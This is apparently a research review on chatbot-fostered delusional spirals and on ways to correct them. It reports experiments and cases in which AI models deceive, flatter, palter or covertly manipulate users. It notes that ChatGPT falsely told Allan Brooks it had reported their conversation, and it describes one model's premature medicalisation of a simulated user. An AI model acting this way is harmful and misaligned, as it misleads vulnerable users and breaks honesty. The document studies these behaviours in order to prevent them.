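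The log study has no figures on how these spirals ended, because none of its 28 behaviors is a user starting to doubt or giving up the belief. The same group also interviewed people who went through spirals, and *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports on nine of them. Many had begun with practical tasks and moved on to large theories or emotional support, and some came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority. The study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, notes that participants rejected the concerns of people around them, including family. It quotes participants who decided that they had been "just wrong", but it doesn't report what changed their minds. For now, the best evidence on that comes from journalists and the support group's moderators.

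That evidence overrepresents people who got out of their spirals. The interviewees came from an online community for people who had been through one, and many of the logs came through the Human Line Project. Someone who still believes has little reason to volunteer for a study of chatbot harm. One of the 19 users in the log study died by suicide. People looking back may also remember a single dramatic moment and forget weeks of growing doubt, although Brooks's transcript records his doubts as they arose.

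Several of these accounts are now part of lawsuits. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and said it had improved how its models respond to distress. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents him, filed three more suits against the company in October 2026. Plaintiffs have reason to stress the product's role in what happened. The transcript shows what ChatGPT wrote, but not why Brooks believed it or exactly why he stopped.

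### Spirals and psychiatric diagnosis

News reports often call these episodes "AI psychosis", which is not a medical term. Psychosis can include hallucinations and disorganized thought as well as delusions. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom without implying a diagnosis, and they had no official diagnoses for the people in their study.

Professionals disagree about whether Brooks was psychotic. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The standard psychiatric manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. Brooks kept his belief despite his brother's warning and nine days of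 near silence from experts, but gave it up within about an hour of getting a good argument against it.

It is also unclear how often chatbots cause such episodes and how often they worsen an illness that was already developing. Researchers interviewed by Columbia Magazine see no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and suspect that the people affected were already close to serious mental illness. Brooks and James say they had no history of it, but Millar had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them would have shown the same signs without a chatbot.

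The distinction affects what kind of help is likely to work. Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis* describes an episode that ended in a hospital, with sleep and medication rather than a better argument. The writer went home within a week of starting to sleep again.

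## An experiment that induced false beliefs with AI and then corrected them

In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, published in 2026, a team that included the lead researcher of the 2024 debunking study let a chatbot mislead people for a few minutes and then corrected the false claims. This is easier to justify than letting a chatbot mislead people for three weeks, as ChatGPT misled Allan Brooks, which no researcher could ethically do. The team calls it "bunking" when an AI argues in favor of a conspiracy theory.

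The debunking studies recruited believers, but for these experiments the researchers needed people whose beliefs could move in either direction. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model screened out descriptions that showed firm belief or disbelief. The researchers kept people who rated the theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, and randomly assigned them to chat with a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. They could send it up to ten messages, and then rated the theory again.

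The people in the bunking group next read that the AI might have given them false information, and answered questions to confirm they understood. Then they talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and the first AI's instructions. The researchers had told the second AI to acknowledge the person's experience without judgment, identify each false claim, and correct it in detail with facts the person could verify. Participants then rated the theory a third time.

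The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, had retrained to rarely refuse requests. The model's instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. The second experiment gave nearly the same instructions to OpenAI's standard GPT-4o.

| Model | Rise in belief after bunking | Fall after the correction | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o retrained not to refuse | 13.6 points | 19.2 points | 5.8 points below the start |
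| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 15.4 points | 3.2 points below the start |

The researchers estimated each change separately, so the columns don't add up exactly. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model misled people almost as effectively as the retrained one.

One participant was unsure about the "chemtrails" theory, which holds that aircraft trails contain secretly sprayed chemicals. This person's rating rose from 49 to 99 after the bunking chat, then fell to 10 after the correction. Few people moved that far, but the case shows that someone can become almost certain of a theory and then nearly reject it in one sitting.

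In the first experiment, the same retrained model produced both the lies and the corrections. The correcting AI had read the whole misleading conversation instead of starting in a fresh context. Unlike the models that reporters tested on excerpts from Brooks's chats, it argued against what it read, presumably because it was told in its instructions that the claims were false. A user who still believes the claims has no reason to tell a chatbot that they are false.

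### How much of the false belief was left

Belief in the theory ended lower than it began. As the newspaper example showed, a retraction alone should not have this effect. The second AI also gave evidence against the theory, and Costello and colleagues had found that such evidence mattered most in debunking.

But the misled participants ended up less skeptical than people who had only heard the case against the theory. Debunking alone lowered belief by 11.2 points in the third experiment, and its effect in the first two was statistically indistinguishable. People who went through bunking and then a correction finished only 3 to 6 points below where they started.

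Odds give a rough idea of how much of bunking's effect may have remained after the correction. With the average changes from the first experiment, someone who starts at 50% (odds of 1) rises to 63.6% (1.75) after bunking and falls to 44.2% (0.79) after the correction. Debunking alone would have brought them to about 39% (0.64). If the correction contained evidence as strong as an ordinary debunking conversation, bunking still multiplied the odds by 0.79/0.64, or about 1.2.

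That would be a small continued influence effect, but the calculation treats group averages as if they came from one person and assumes that the two sets of evidence were equally strong. Participants could end the corrective chat after a single message, so some may have received less evidence. They may also have been tired by then.

Some of the fall may reflect participants giving the rating they thought the researchers wanted, rather than a change of mind. They had just confirmed that the AI had told them falsehoods, so they could easily guess that the third rating was supposed to be lower. In the study of antisemitic theories, simply telling participants that a belief was a conspiracy theory lowered their ratings by about 4 points. A similar effect here would leave most of the fall of 15 to 19 points unexplained, but it could explain why belief ended below its starting point.

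### A misleading AI can be the more popular one

Before they learned of the deception, participants in the first two experiments rated the bunking AI as more informative and more collaborative than the debunking AI. They also thought its arguments were stronger and did not see it as noticeably more biased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after bunking.

Because these people had started out unsure, they can't have liked the bunking AI only because it told them what they already believed. Another possible reason is that arguments for a secret plot are more novel than arguments against one. Whatever the reason, users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot has informed them, and a developer who trained a model on such ratings could reward it for misleading people.

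Participants' prior trust in AI did not consistently predict how much either kind of conversation changed their beliefs. Committed believers, by contrast, had changed their minds more if they trusted AI more. The difference may be due to the participants, since undecided people have less need to trust a source before considering its argument.

Debunking still produced more very large changes in belief than bunking did. It also greatly improved the mock social media posts participants wrote, while bunking had little effect on them. People may be willing to consider a conspiracy theory in private before they will promote it under their own name.

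### Instructing the AI to be truthful

In the third experiment, both the bunking and the debunking model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The restriction hardly affected debunking, but bunking raised belief by just under 5 points (plausible range 2.8 to 6.9), compared with about 12 for the same model without the restriction.

The instruction worked partly because the AI sometimes switched sides. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory. The researchers read 60 of these and found that it often began by defending the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, even though the model had been told to raise it.

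The average for the other 85% follows from these figures. If *x* is the rise in belief when the model did as instructed, then

0.15 × (−14.4) + 0.85 × *x* ≈ 4.8

which makes *x* about 8 points. Weaker arguments therefore account for the drop from 12 to 8, and conversations in which the model failed to argue its side account for most of the rest. The researchers put the loss of persuasiveness in the compliant conversations at 67%, but that number fits the share of the effect that *remained*, since 8 is about two-thirds of 12. Their comparison with debunking also points to a figure of about 8.

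The model still had some success at misleading people with accurate statements. The researchers had another AI system, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, check each factual claim against online sources and score its accuracy from 0 to 100. Without the restriction, the standard model's claims averaged 77 when bunking and 89 when debunking. With the restriction, the averages were 90 and 91. Even in the most accurate quarter of bunking conversations, belief rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third.

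Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression. Suppose someone wonders whether the government is secretly drugging a town. A chatbot could truthfully say that the CIA once gave people drugs without their knowledge, that it destroyed many of the records, and that officials decline to discuss current intelligence programs. None of this is evidence about the town, because a chatbot looking for suspicious-sounding facts could have found these whether or not the plot was real.

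Listing false claims may not correct a belief created by paltering, because there may be none to list. The correction has to explain what the true statements left out. The researchers' instructions to the second AI focused on false claims, yet belief also fell considerably after the correction in the third experiment. The second AI may have supplied the missing context without being explicitly asked, or people may have discounted the first AI's selection of facts because they were told it had misled them.

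### Models that refuse

The researchers also tested several newer models with their standard safeguards in place and allowed them to lie. Truth had no consistent advantage across these models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. This shows that a capable model need not follow an instruction to promote them, and that developers can reduce bunking through training.

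However, refusing explicit orders to promote a conspiracy theory gives only limited protection. Brooks never asked ChatGPT to convince him of something false. A model that refuses such orders could still gradually start supporting a user's theory over hundreds of messages, because no single message would look like a request to deceive anyone.

### Telling people they were misled, and telling them why it was false

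The corrections in the bunking experiments included both a disclosure that the AI had misled people and a rebuttal of what it had said. Nobody received only one of these, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the fall in belief.

Research on debriefing, the explanation that experimenters give participants after deceiving them, suggests that disclosure alone is often not enough. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, had people read misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher than in a group that read something harmless. It was still 8.4 points higher among people who got a standard debrief before answering, and the difference between the two figures could have been due to chance. Standard debriefs worked more reliably on nonpolitical myths, such as the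 claim that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

The team then gave participants a detailed fact-check soon after the misinformation and required them to tick a box affirming that they had seen false information. In two experiments, this raised belief accuracy by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debrief had no discernible effect. The corrections in the bunking experiments were also prompt and detailed, and participants had to acknowledge the deception, so these corrections may have worked better than a chatbot's brief apology would.

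Even the improved debrief combined several components, and the box that participants ticked also stated the correct answer. Someone who has just affirmed that there is no evidence for a claim may feel obliged to rate it as false. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how sincere or lasting the changes were.

Older research on belief perseverance suggests the same thing. In a standard experiment, participants read an invented study and two invented case histories suggesting that firefighters who take risks are better at their job. Many still believe in the connection after learning that the researchers made it all up. They no longer have any evidence for it, but they may have thought of their own reasons why bold firefighters would do well, and the disclosure doesn't refute those reasons. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*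 tested two remedies for belief perseverance, awareness training and counter-speech.

Disclosure can do much more while the persuasion is still going on. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot secretly tried to steer them toward a harmful view, for instance by making risky investments sound sensible. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, these participants saw labels on its manipulative messages and could click to see the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

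Belief moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them. The interface did not supply facts against the chatbot's claims, so people in this setting resisted most of the influence without a rebuttal. But participants rated their beliefs only before and after the whole conversation, so the ratings can't show whether the notice undid the effect of the first three replies or only blocked the effect of later ones.

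The labels came from the chatbot's own record of which tactic it planned to use, which is another advantage that ordinary software would lack. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier hardly ever agreed with human judges beyond chance, and two human judges agreed only moderately with each other.

At the end, the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do. Both groups then rated its advice lower than before, though the group that had seen no earlier warning still rated it higher than the other group did. The researchers did not ask about the belief itself again, so the experiment shows that people think less of advice after learning of its hidden aim, but not whether they give up the belief it led them to.

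Simply telling people a chatbot's aim has produced mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment in which about 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot, found that disclosing its persuasive intent reduced persuasion, although about a fifth of the people who saw the disclosure could not correctly recall it. In *Just the Facts*, announcing the debunking chatbot's aim did not detectably weaken its effect. Both disclosures accompanied the attempt to persuade, so neither experiment tested disclosing the aim after the chatbot had already persuaded someone.

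### Corrections outside a debrief

The bunking participants also heard from researchers, who had some authority, that the AI had misled them. In ordinary use, the correction might come from the chatbot itself. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, studied this situation with 120 people and a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew falsely said either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, the participant got a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page.

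Belief fell by 2.8 points on a seven-point scale when Drew corrected itself, 3.0 when Dr. Kerry gave the correction, and 2.6 when the web page did. These differences were not significant. With about 34 people per group in the analysis, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest advantage for one source, but there was no sign that a chatbot's own correction is useless.

Drew's reputation did depend on who made the correction. On a seven-point scale, people rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 if it corrected itself and 4.8 if either of the others did, with a similar gap for expertise. One participant in the Dr. Kerry group concluded that Drew had been so friendly to cover up its lies. Sen and Lee say that self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged, but they report no ratings from before the error and had no group in which Drew made no error. Their results show that Drew's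 credibility was higher when it corrected itself than in the other groups, but it may still have fallen.

Among people who corrected their belief after hearing from Drew itself, those who had told it more about themselves changed more. This was not true of the other two groups. The link is only a correlation, and people had no pride at stake in a belief about spinach. Drew also made one factual error in a session of about 15 minutes, whereas the bunking AI argued for a theory throughout the conversation.

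### Whether the correction lasts

The misled participants last rated their belief right after the correction, and the main results include no later follow-up. The experiment also had no misled group that went uncorrected. The correction probably still explains the immediate 15-point drop, because belief is unlikely to fall that much within minutes on its own. But a follow-up several weeks later would need an uncorrected group for comparison, since the effect of bunking might fade by then even without a correction.

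The nearest evidence comes from a study of invented news stories. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, recruited readers of an Irish news site early in the COVID-19 pandemic, showed each of them two of four fake stories, such as one claiming that coffee drinkers had milder symptoms, and then debriefed them in detail. When 1,547 of these readers answered questions again a week later, they were less likely to believe or falsely remember the stories they had seen, and the stories no longer affected their health plans.

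Greene and Murphy also chose not to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic. They compared the old stories with the two that each person had not yet seen, so some of the decline could be ordinary forgetting. The stories had little influence to begin with. For example, a story about privacy problems in a contact-tracing app reduced people's intention to download the app by about 5%. Greene and Murphy describe an earlier study in which people who had received a specific debrief were less likely than newcomers to falsely remember the fake stories six months later.

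Corrections of existing false beliefs have varied widely in how long they last. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom whose benefits were still detectable two weeks later. It also cites COVID-19 fact-checks in the United States, Britain and Canada whose effects disappeared within weeks.

The lasting result of correcting a belief that an AI has just created depends on whether the effect of the false claim or that of the correction fades faster. Psychologists have described a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a claim but forget the warning that came with it. The standard GPT-4o model raised belief by 11.9 points, and the correction lowered it by 15.4. If both effects faded by half, as the effect of debunking antisemitic theories roughly did in a month, belief would still be about 2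 points below where it started. If the correction lost half its effect and the false claim lost none, participants would end up believing the claim about 4 points more than before they took part.

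## Designing corrections for beliefs the AI itself fostered

Nobody has compared ways for a chatbot to correct a belief that it spent weeks building up, so designers have to assemble one from parts that researchers have studied separately. Some parts are tested, meaning that researchers varied them and measured what people believed afterwards. Others are inferred from related experiments, and several are untested.

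### When a chatbot's reversal is worth believing

A chatbot correcting itself has an advantage, since a meta-analysis found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the falsehood. But a sycophantic chatbot may withdraw a claim only because the user has begun to doubt it, whereas a newspaper usually retracts a story for a better reason than that.

By Bayes' theorem, a chatbot's reversal is stronger evidence against a claim if the chatbot rarely backs down from true claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user is 80% sure of something a chatbot said (odds of 4 to 1). The user challenges the claim, and the chatbot backs down. If it backs down from 90% of its false claims and 80% of its true ones, the reversal multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.9, and the user's belief should fall only to 78%. If it backs down from still 90% of its false claims but just 10% of its true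 ones, the reversal multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9, and the belief should fall to 31%.

A retraction is therefore convincing only if the chatbot rarely retracts true statements. Developers can measure this by challenging a chatbot's correct answers and counting how often it retracts them.

The user could also conclude that a chatbot that gives in so easily would have praised anything, so its praise, like the withdrawn newspaper story, was never evidence. That conclusion would almost completely correct someone who originally saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of having solved a famous problem, unless they had since found other reasons for the belief. Nobody has tested whether users draw this conclusion, and Micky Small kept believing ChatGPT after its first apology.

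### Two remedies that only partly work

Developers would have less need for corrections if they could stop chatbots from fostering false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* uses a mathematical model to test two ways to prevent this.

The simulated user starts 50% sure of a claim that is false in the model, such as that vaccines are dangerous. In each round, she states an opinion chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to lie.

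The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' theorem. Each report multiplies or divides her odds on the falsehood by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After twelve more reports for the falsehood than against it, her belief in it rises from 50% to over 99%, which the researchers call a catastrophic spiral.

Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common when even 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users spiraled.

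The first remedy, preventing the chatbot from lying, reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. When the user voices the false belief, each of the two facts has a 40% chance of supporting it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A truthful sycophant can therefore encourage her 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot.

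The second remedy is to tell the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic, and she estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. This made spirals much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that range, the flattery became easier to detect. Combining the remedies didn't eliminate spirals either. Informed users were more vulnerable to the truthful sycophant than to the lying one, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of flattery.

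As with paltering, a correction has to supply the facts the chatbot left out. The model can't show how much an outside check would help, because the simulated user learns everything from the chatbot.

### Noticing the problem

Before a chatbot can correct a belief, the system has to detect that the conversation has gone wrong. Researchers have tested this detection on models but haven't measured whether improving it changes what real users believe.

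*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who had gone through delusional spirals, with a range of models answering in the chatbot's place. These included GPT-4o, which had written many of the original replies. An AI judge checked the new replies for harmful behavior. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviors, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 15.6% of cases, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three are now older models, and newer or larger models were not always better.

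Giving GPT-5.4 an additional 100 messages of the earlier conversation raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points, even after controlling for how the chatbot had already been behaving.

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, the simulated-user study that 404 Media covered, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) found that a long conversation history can also help. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. They then gave five models none, part or all of this conversation, as if the models had written the chatbot's side, followed by a worrying new message from Lee.

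Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full history. GPT-5.2 Instant's average fell from 0.33 to 0.04 when it had the first 50 turns, and it more often challenged Lee's beliefs and referred him to other people. Claude Opus 4.5 also responded more safely when it had some history.

The different results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 may be due to the test material. Lee's test messages contained obvious warning signs, such as a plan to stop his psychiatric medication, while real conversations can drift for hundreds of messages without one. Nicholls and colleagues also collected only one reply to most messages.

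A model that detects a problem may still not respond usefully. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated user's slide into psychosis. The table shows when some of the models first described his experiences as a possible mental health problem, and when they first advised him to talk to chatbots less or stop altogether.

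| Model | First raised a mental health problem | First advised stepping away | Days with that advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 7 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Never | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Never | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

Each model had only one conversation, and the script did not change in response to its advice. Earlier correction isn't always better. Sterna and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response as premature medicalization because it treated mild odd experiences as illness.

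False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is a delusional spiral, and a detector catches 95% of spirals but wrongly flags 1% of other conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 95 spirals and 999 ordinary conversations, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The system should therefore check a flagged user's claims before telling the user that they are deluded.

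A model can improve detection by assessing the user's beliefs throughout the conversation. In an example from *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a simulated former teacher plans to remove her mother from a medical facility against medical advice. The model replied more safely when it had identified the former teacher's delusion at each earlier turn. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that tying the AI's replies to a running score of delusional language substantially reduced the escalation.

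Such tests may not match what users see, because most researchers reach models through an API rather than the ordinary app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two and found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. The same API endpoint also reversed its behavior within two months.

### Who delivers the correction

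The chatbot that fostered a false belief can correct it in the same conversation. Sen and Lee tested this for a small error and found that a chatbot named Drew corrected its own false health claim about spinach roughly as well as an expert chatbot or a web page did. Participants said they took the correction as a sign of honesty, saw the error as a good-faith mistake, or thought Drew was learning. Those explanations apply less well to a chatbot that has flattered a user for three weeks, and self-correction after a long spiral is untested.

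A fresh context removes the history that may be distorting the model's replies. In the results from Lee's conversation, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro gave much less risky replies without the history, but Grok 4.1 Fast was risky either way, and GPT-5.2 and Claude did better with the history. A fresh context also leaves the model without the claims it needs to correct.

A system could combine the two by extracting the claims from the old conversation, stating them neutrally, and having a fresh instance of the model check each one. The original chatbot could then present the results. The corrective debriefs in the bunking experiments came close to this, but the researchers had told the second AI that the first had lied. Nobody has tested a system that has to detect the false claims without being told about them.

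Another company's model may provide a more independent opinion, but not if the user asks it a leading question, as Allan Brooks did when he first consulted Gemini. A person with relevant knowledge is more independent still, and can stay in touch afterwards. No experiment has compared a person with a chatbot at correcting a belief that an AI fostered. But when someone is in danger, there is reason to involve a person regardless of which is more persuasive, because a chatbot can't visit the user or stay with them.

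### What the correction says

The correction should name the false claim, and experiments on retractions support this. Gemini 3 Pro didn't do this when Lee wanted to stop taking his mood stabilizers. It urged him to continue, but argued that they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. Nicholls and colleagues call this harm reduction within the frame. The advice was sound, but the argument for it reinforced the delusion, and Lee could have dismissed the advice by deciding that Gemini had misunderstood the simulation.

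Claude Opus 4.5 usually interrupted the story instead. It dropped the persona from the earlier conversation, admitted that it had helped build the delusion, and urged Lee to contact other people. GPT-5.2 also apologized for not redirecting him sooner. Nicholls and colleagues think such admissions make a late correction feel less like a betrayal, because they explain why the chatbot changed its position. This is plausible but untested, because Lee was fictional and nobody measured a real person's response. At other times GPT-5.2 treated the earlier claims as metaphors, which might seem dishonest to a user who had taken them literally.

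How a chatbot should explain its error is also uncertain. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people pairs of chatbot apologies to a fictional user. Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake over a bare "I'm sorry" or an expression of sympathy. But they preferred sympathy after a biased answer, and had no clear preference after an invented citation.

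Of these errors, an invented citation is the most similar to an invented breakthrough, so it is discouraging that people showed no preference among the apologies for it. Alice had also spotted each error herself, and the researchers deliberately left out mistakes involving flattery. They asked which apology people liked but did not test which one changed a belief.

Research on robots is no more settled. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. In one study it describes, blaming outside factors repaired trust best and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it worst. But Ashktorab and colleagues cite work in which robots kept more trust by accepting responsibility than by shifting blame.

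The explanation that accompanies a correction should be true and should help the user see which of the chatbot's other statements are unreliable. A designer shouldn't choose an explanation just because it restores the most trust, since someone who has spent weeks believing a sycophantic chatbot probably trusted it too much to begin with.

The best-tested part of the correction is specific evidence, together with an account of what really happened. A chatbot that only apologized would omit what mattered most in the debunking experiments.

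### Tone and timing

McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

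A correction in the same chatty style might benefit too, but it would rely on the quality that made the falsehood persuasive. Claude became warmer toward Lee as the history grew longer, and Nicholls and colleagues can't say whether that warmth would make a real user more willing to listen or more attached to the chatbot. Condescension may weaken a correction from an AI, and rapport added little in the debunking experiments, so plain courtesy seems safest. That is an inference, because nobody has tested different tones for a chatbot's correction after a long spiral.

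Delay weakened corrections in the meta-analysis, which favors acting early. An early correction may also reach users before they spend money or leave a job, but an early alarm is more likely to be false. The AI could reasonably check the facts early and mention illness only when the signs are clearer.

A user's request for a reality check is an obvious opportunity to correct the belief, because the user is already asking for evidence. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. After repeated requests, the system could also have a fresh instance review the conversation, though this is untested.

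### Checks outside the chat

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people check the assistant's answers. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click it, and the rest saw neither the icon nor the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

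People who choose to check may already be more skeptical, so their results don't isolate the check's effect. Requiring everyone to click avoids part of this problem. The icon's failure still suggests that a correction should give the user something specific to do, since the standard reminder that AI can make mistakes is easy to ignore.

A useful check must be able to show that the belief is wrong. Asking the same chatbot "are you sure?" isn't enough if it always answers yes. A user with a program can run it on a problem whose answer is already known. A user with a proof can take it to a mathematician or use a proof checker, which verifies every step mechanically. If they use a proof checker, someone still has to confirm that the theorem as entered means what the user thinks it does.

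### A correction for a supposed breakthrough

Suppose a chatbot has told a user that they discovered a formula, n² + n + 41, that produces a prime number for every whole number *n*. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) The user has asked several times whether the discovery is real and is about to quit their job to work on it. The table presents a possible correction line by line.

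| The chatbot's message | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "I told you that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. That is false." | Restates the claim and withdraws it | Tested with news stories |
| "If n is 40, you get 1,681, which is 41 × 41." | Gives specific evidence | Tested in debunking conversations |
| "It does work for every number from 0 to 39, and I only tried those." | Explains why the formula seemed to work | Tested with fictional events, inferred here |
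| "Mathematicians have known about this pattern since the 1700s." | Corrects the claim that it is new | Inferred |
| "I called it historic each time you asked. Those answers weren't separate checks." | Admits the chatbot's part and discounts its reassurances | Untested |
| "You don't need to trust me. Try 40 on a calculator, then show a math teacher." | Moves the decision outside the chat | Inferred |
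| "Please don't resign before you've done that." | Prevents a costly mistake | Untested |
| "This may be upsetting after so much work. Who could you talk to today?" | Prepares for distress and involves another person | Untested |

The chatbot gives the counterexample before apologizing so that the user can check it without first deciding whether to trust the chatbot. The chatbot also concedes that the pattern is real, which explains the 40 successful results.

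The admission describes only what the chatbot wrote, which the user can confirm by scrolling up. It leaves out why the chatbot flattered the user, because a chatbot's account of its own motives may also be made up. When ChatGPT confessed to Brooks, it also falsely said it had reported the conversation to OpenAI.

Few supposed breakthroughs can be refuted by a single calculation. Brooks's theory couldn't be, because its terms were vague. In such a case, the chatbot could point to a test it had wrongly reported as a success, or say that the theory makes no prediction definite enough to check. It shouldn't rely only on how unlikely a breakthrough is, because people do sometimes make real discoveries with AI.

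### What developers and regulators have proposed

Anthropic has tested its models much as Nicholls and colleagues did, by giving them an existing conversation to continue. This shows whether a model can change course after earlier mistakes. In its report on Claude Opus 4.5, the company also found that the model encouraged delusions markedly less often than the previous generation did.

Claude's constitution, which sets out the principles Anthropic wants the model to follow, favors good judgment over fixed rules and lets Claude acknowledge uncertainty about whether it is conscious. Nicholls and colleagues suspect that this is why Claude gave Lee vague answers about its inner life when it had no conversation history. If a user believes that a chatbot is conscious and needs rescuing, the chatbot could say plainly that it made up the rescue story while leaving open whether it is conscious.

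OpenAI has acknowledged that sycophancy can raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence, and says that later models handle both better. A safer model improves future replies, but it doesn't help people who have stopped using the chatbot and still believe what it told them.

In December 2025, a group of US Attorneys General (2025) asked 13 AI developers to address this gap. Their letter on "sycophantic and delusional outputs" proposes 16 changes, including notifying users "promptly, clearly, and directly" if they were exposed to potentially harmful outputs of this kind. Other changes include public logs of incidents and corrective measures, a published response time (such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs), and recalls of products that a company can't make safe. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025),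 42 attorneys general took part. They asked the companies to commit to the changes by January 16, 2026.

The letter is a request, not a regulation, but the attorneys general warn that companies without adequate safeguards may be breaking existing state laws. It doesn't specify what a notice to users should contain. Research on debriefing suggests that a notice saying only "you may have received misleading information" would often be too weak, and that it should identify the misleading claims and explain what is wrong with them.

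Deciding whom to notify would be difficult too. The letter defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, including outputs that make the chatbot seem human. That could cover a wrong train time as well as a three-week fantasy. Automated screening would also make mistakes, since the AI judge in *DelusionEval* had an accuracy of only 77.9% against human raters.

The attorneys general also want a warning permanently visible on the screen where users type. Liao and Sundar's result for the warning icon gives little reason to expect this to help much, though a more prominent warning might do better.

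### How a correction can do harm

A chatbot that corrects users too readily may talk them out of true beliefs. A user might have found a real error in a published proof, or have good grounds for suspecting an employer of fraud. Training a model only on examples of delusion could teach it to treat every surprising claim as delusional. Developers should therefore include unusual but true claims in the training data, and count wrongful corrections as failures. A correction based on a specific counterexample also gives the user something to dispute, unlike a suggestion that they may be unwell.

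Users may also accept the correction for the same poor reason that they accepted the original claim. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an assistant with a consistently unhelpful record still persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answers. Its influence fell to about the level of chance (21%) only when people started out very confident and also got feedback showing it was unhelpful. Without feedback, models changed the minds of unsure participants 89% of the time.

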